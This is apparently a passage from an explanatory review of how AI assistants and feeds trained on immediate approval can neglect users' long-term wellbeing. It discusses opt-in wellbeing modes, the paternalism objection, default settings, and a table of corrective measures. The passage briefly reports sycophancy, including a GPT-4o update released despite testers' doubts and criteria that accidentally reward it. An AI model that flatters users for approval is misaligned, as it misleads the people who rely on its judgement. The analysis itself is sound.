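Written principles matter only if developers apply them in training and in decisions about releases. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. Written criteria can also reward sycophancy by accident, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with their criteria for social harmony.

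Anderson and colleagues argue that principles and interface changes will keep conflicting with a model's training as long as that training rewards immediate approval. They want every provider to offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. The default could stay as it is for tasks like coding, where users can judge success immediately. Providers would disclose what each mode optimises for and repeat the same wellbeing tests after major updates. The paper doesn't report a trial of such a mode.

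### Who decides what users ought to want?

A company that trains an assistant to put wellbeing ahead of approval has to choose a definition of wellbeing. Critics consider this paternalistic. People disagree about what makes a life go well, and a company has no obvious authority to settle the question for its customers. The company may also mistake an unusual preference for a weakness.

Surveys don't fully avoid the objection, because companies choose the questions. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds a harmless-looking question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

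Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode themselves and could overrule the assistant or switch it off. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, based on the evidence and the user's own goals. They also point out that the present approach isn't neutral, because training on approval at the end of a conversation already gives more weight to the user's immediate satisfaction than to later regret. This is a good answer to the claim that companies can avoid the choice, but it doesn't show that they would choose well.

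A wellbeing mode that users have to find and turn on may also reach few of the people it would help. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, reported that 0.72% of people turned on a setting that hides the number of likes when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. Making a wellbeing mode the default would reach many more people, but the company would then largely be choosing for them. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels can steer people, and want auditors to examine both.

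Letting Alice overrule the assistant raises the same problem as her request for fast food, because the assistant may give in just when she had wanted it to refuse. One compromise is to let her decide in advance how hard it should be to cancel her healthy-eating plan.

The paternalism objection is weakest when users, like Alice, set the goal and can change it. It is much stronger when a company picks a wellbeing scale and trains everyone's assistant to raise the score. It doesn't apply to limits that protect other people, such as the tenant whose landlord wants to send a frightening letter.

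The table matches each correction to the failures it addresses and the costs it adds.

| Correction | Failure it addresses | Cost it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Random surveys about single items | Selection bias in who reacts; choices that differ from values | Interruptions, weak predictions for users who weren't asked, and sensitivity to wording |
| Value model with an anchor | Treating every kind of engagement as approval | Assumptions about why people click, which are hard to check |
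| Return visits as a target | Temptation that lengthens sessions but puts people off returning | Long experiments, and rewards for habit and dependence |
| Follow-up on later outcomes | Ratings given before the result; sycophancy | Delay, expense, loss of privacy, and difficulty tracing the cause |
| Buttons for showing disinterest | Impulsive use that the system mistakes for preference | Effort and foresight from users, few of whom take part |
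| Collective steering | Minority tastes that the system fails to learn | Coordination, and an opening for manipulation |
| Written requests | Goals that past behaviour doesn't reveal | Effort from users, and feeds that follow aspirations too literally |
| Written principles and expert review | Sycophancy and low-quality content that users reward | Expert labour, and a company's judgement in place of the user's |
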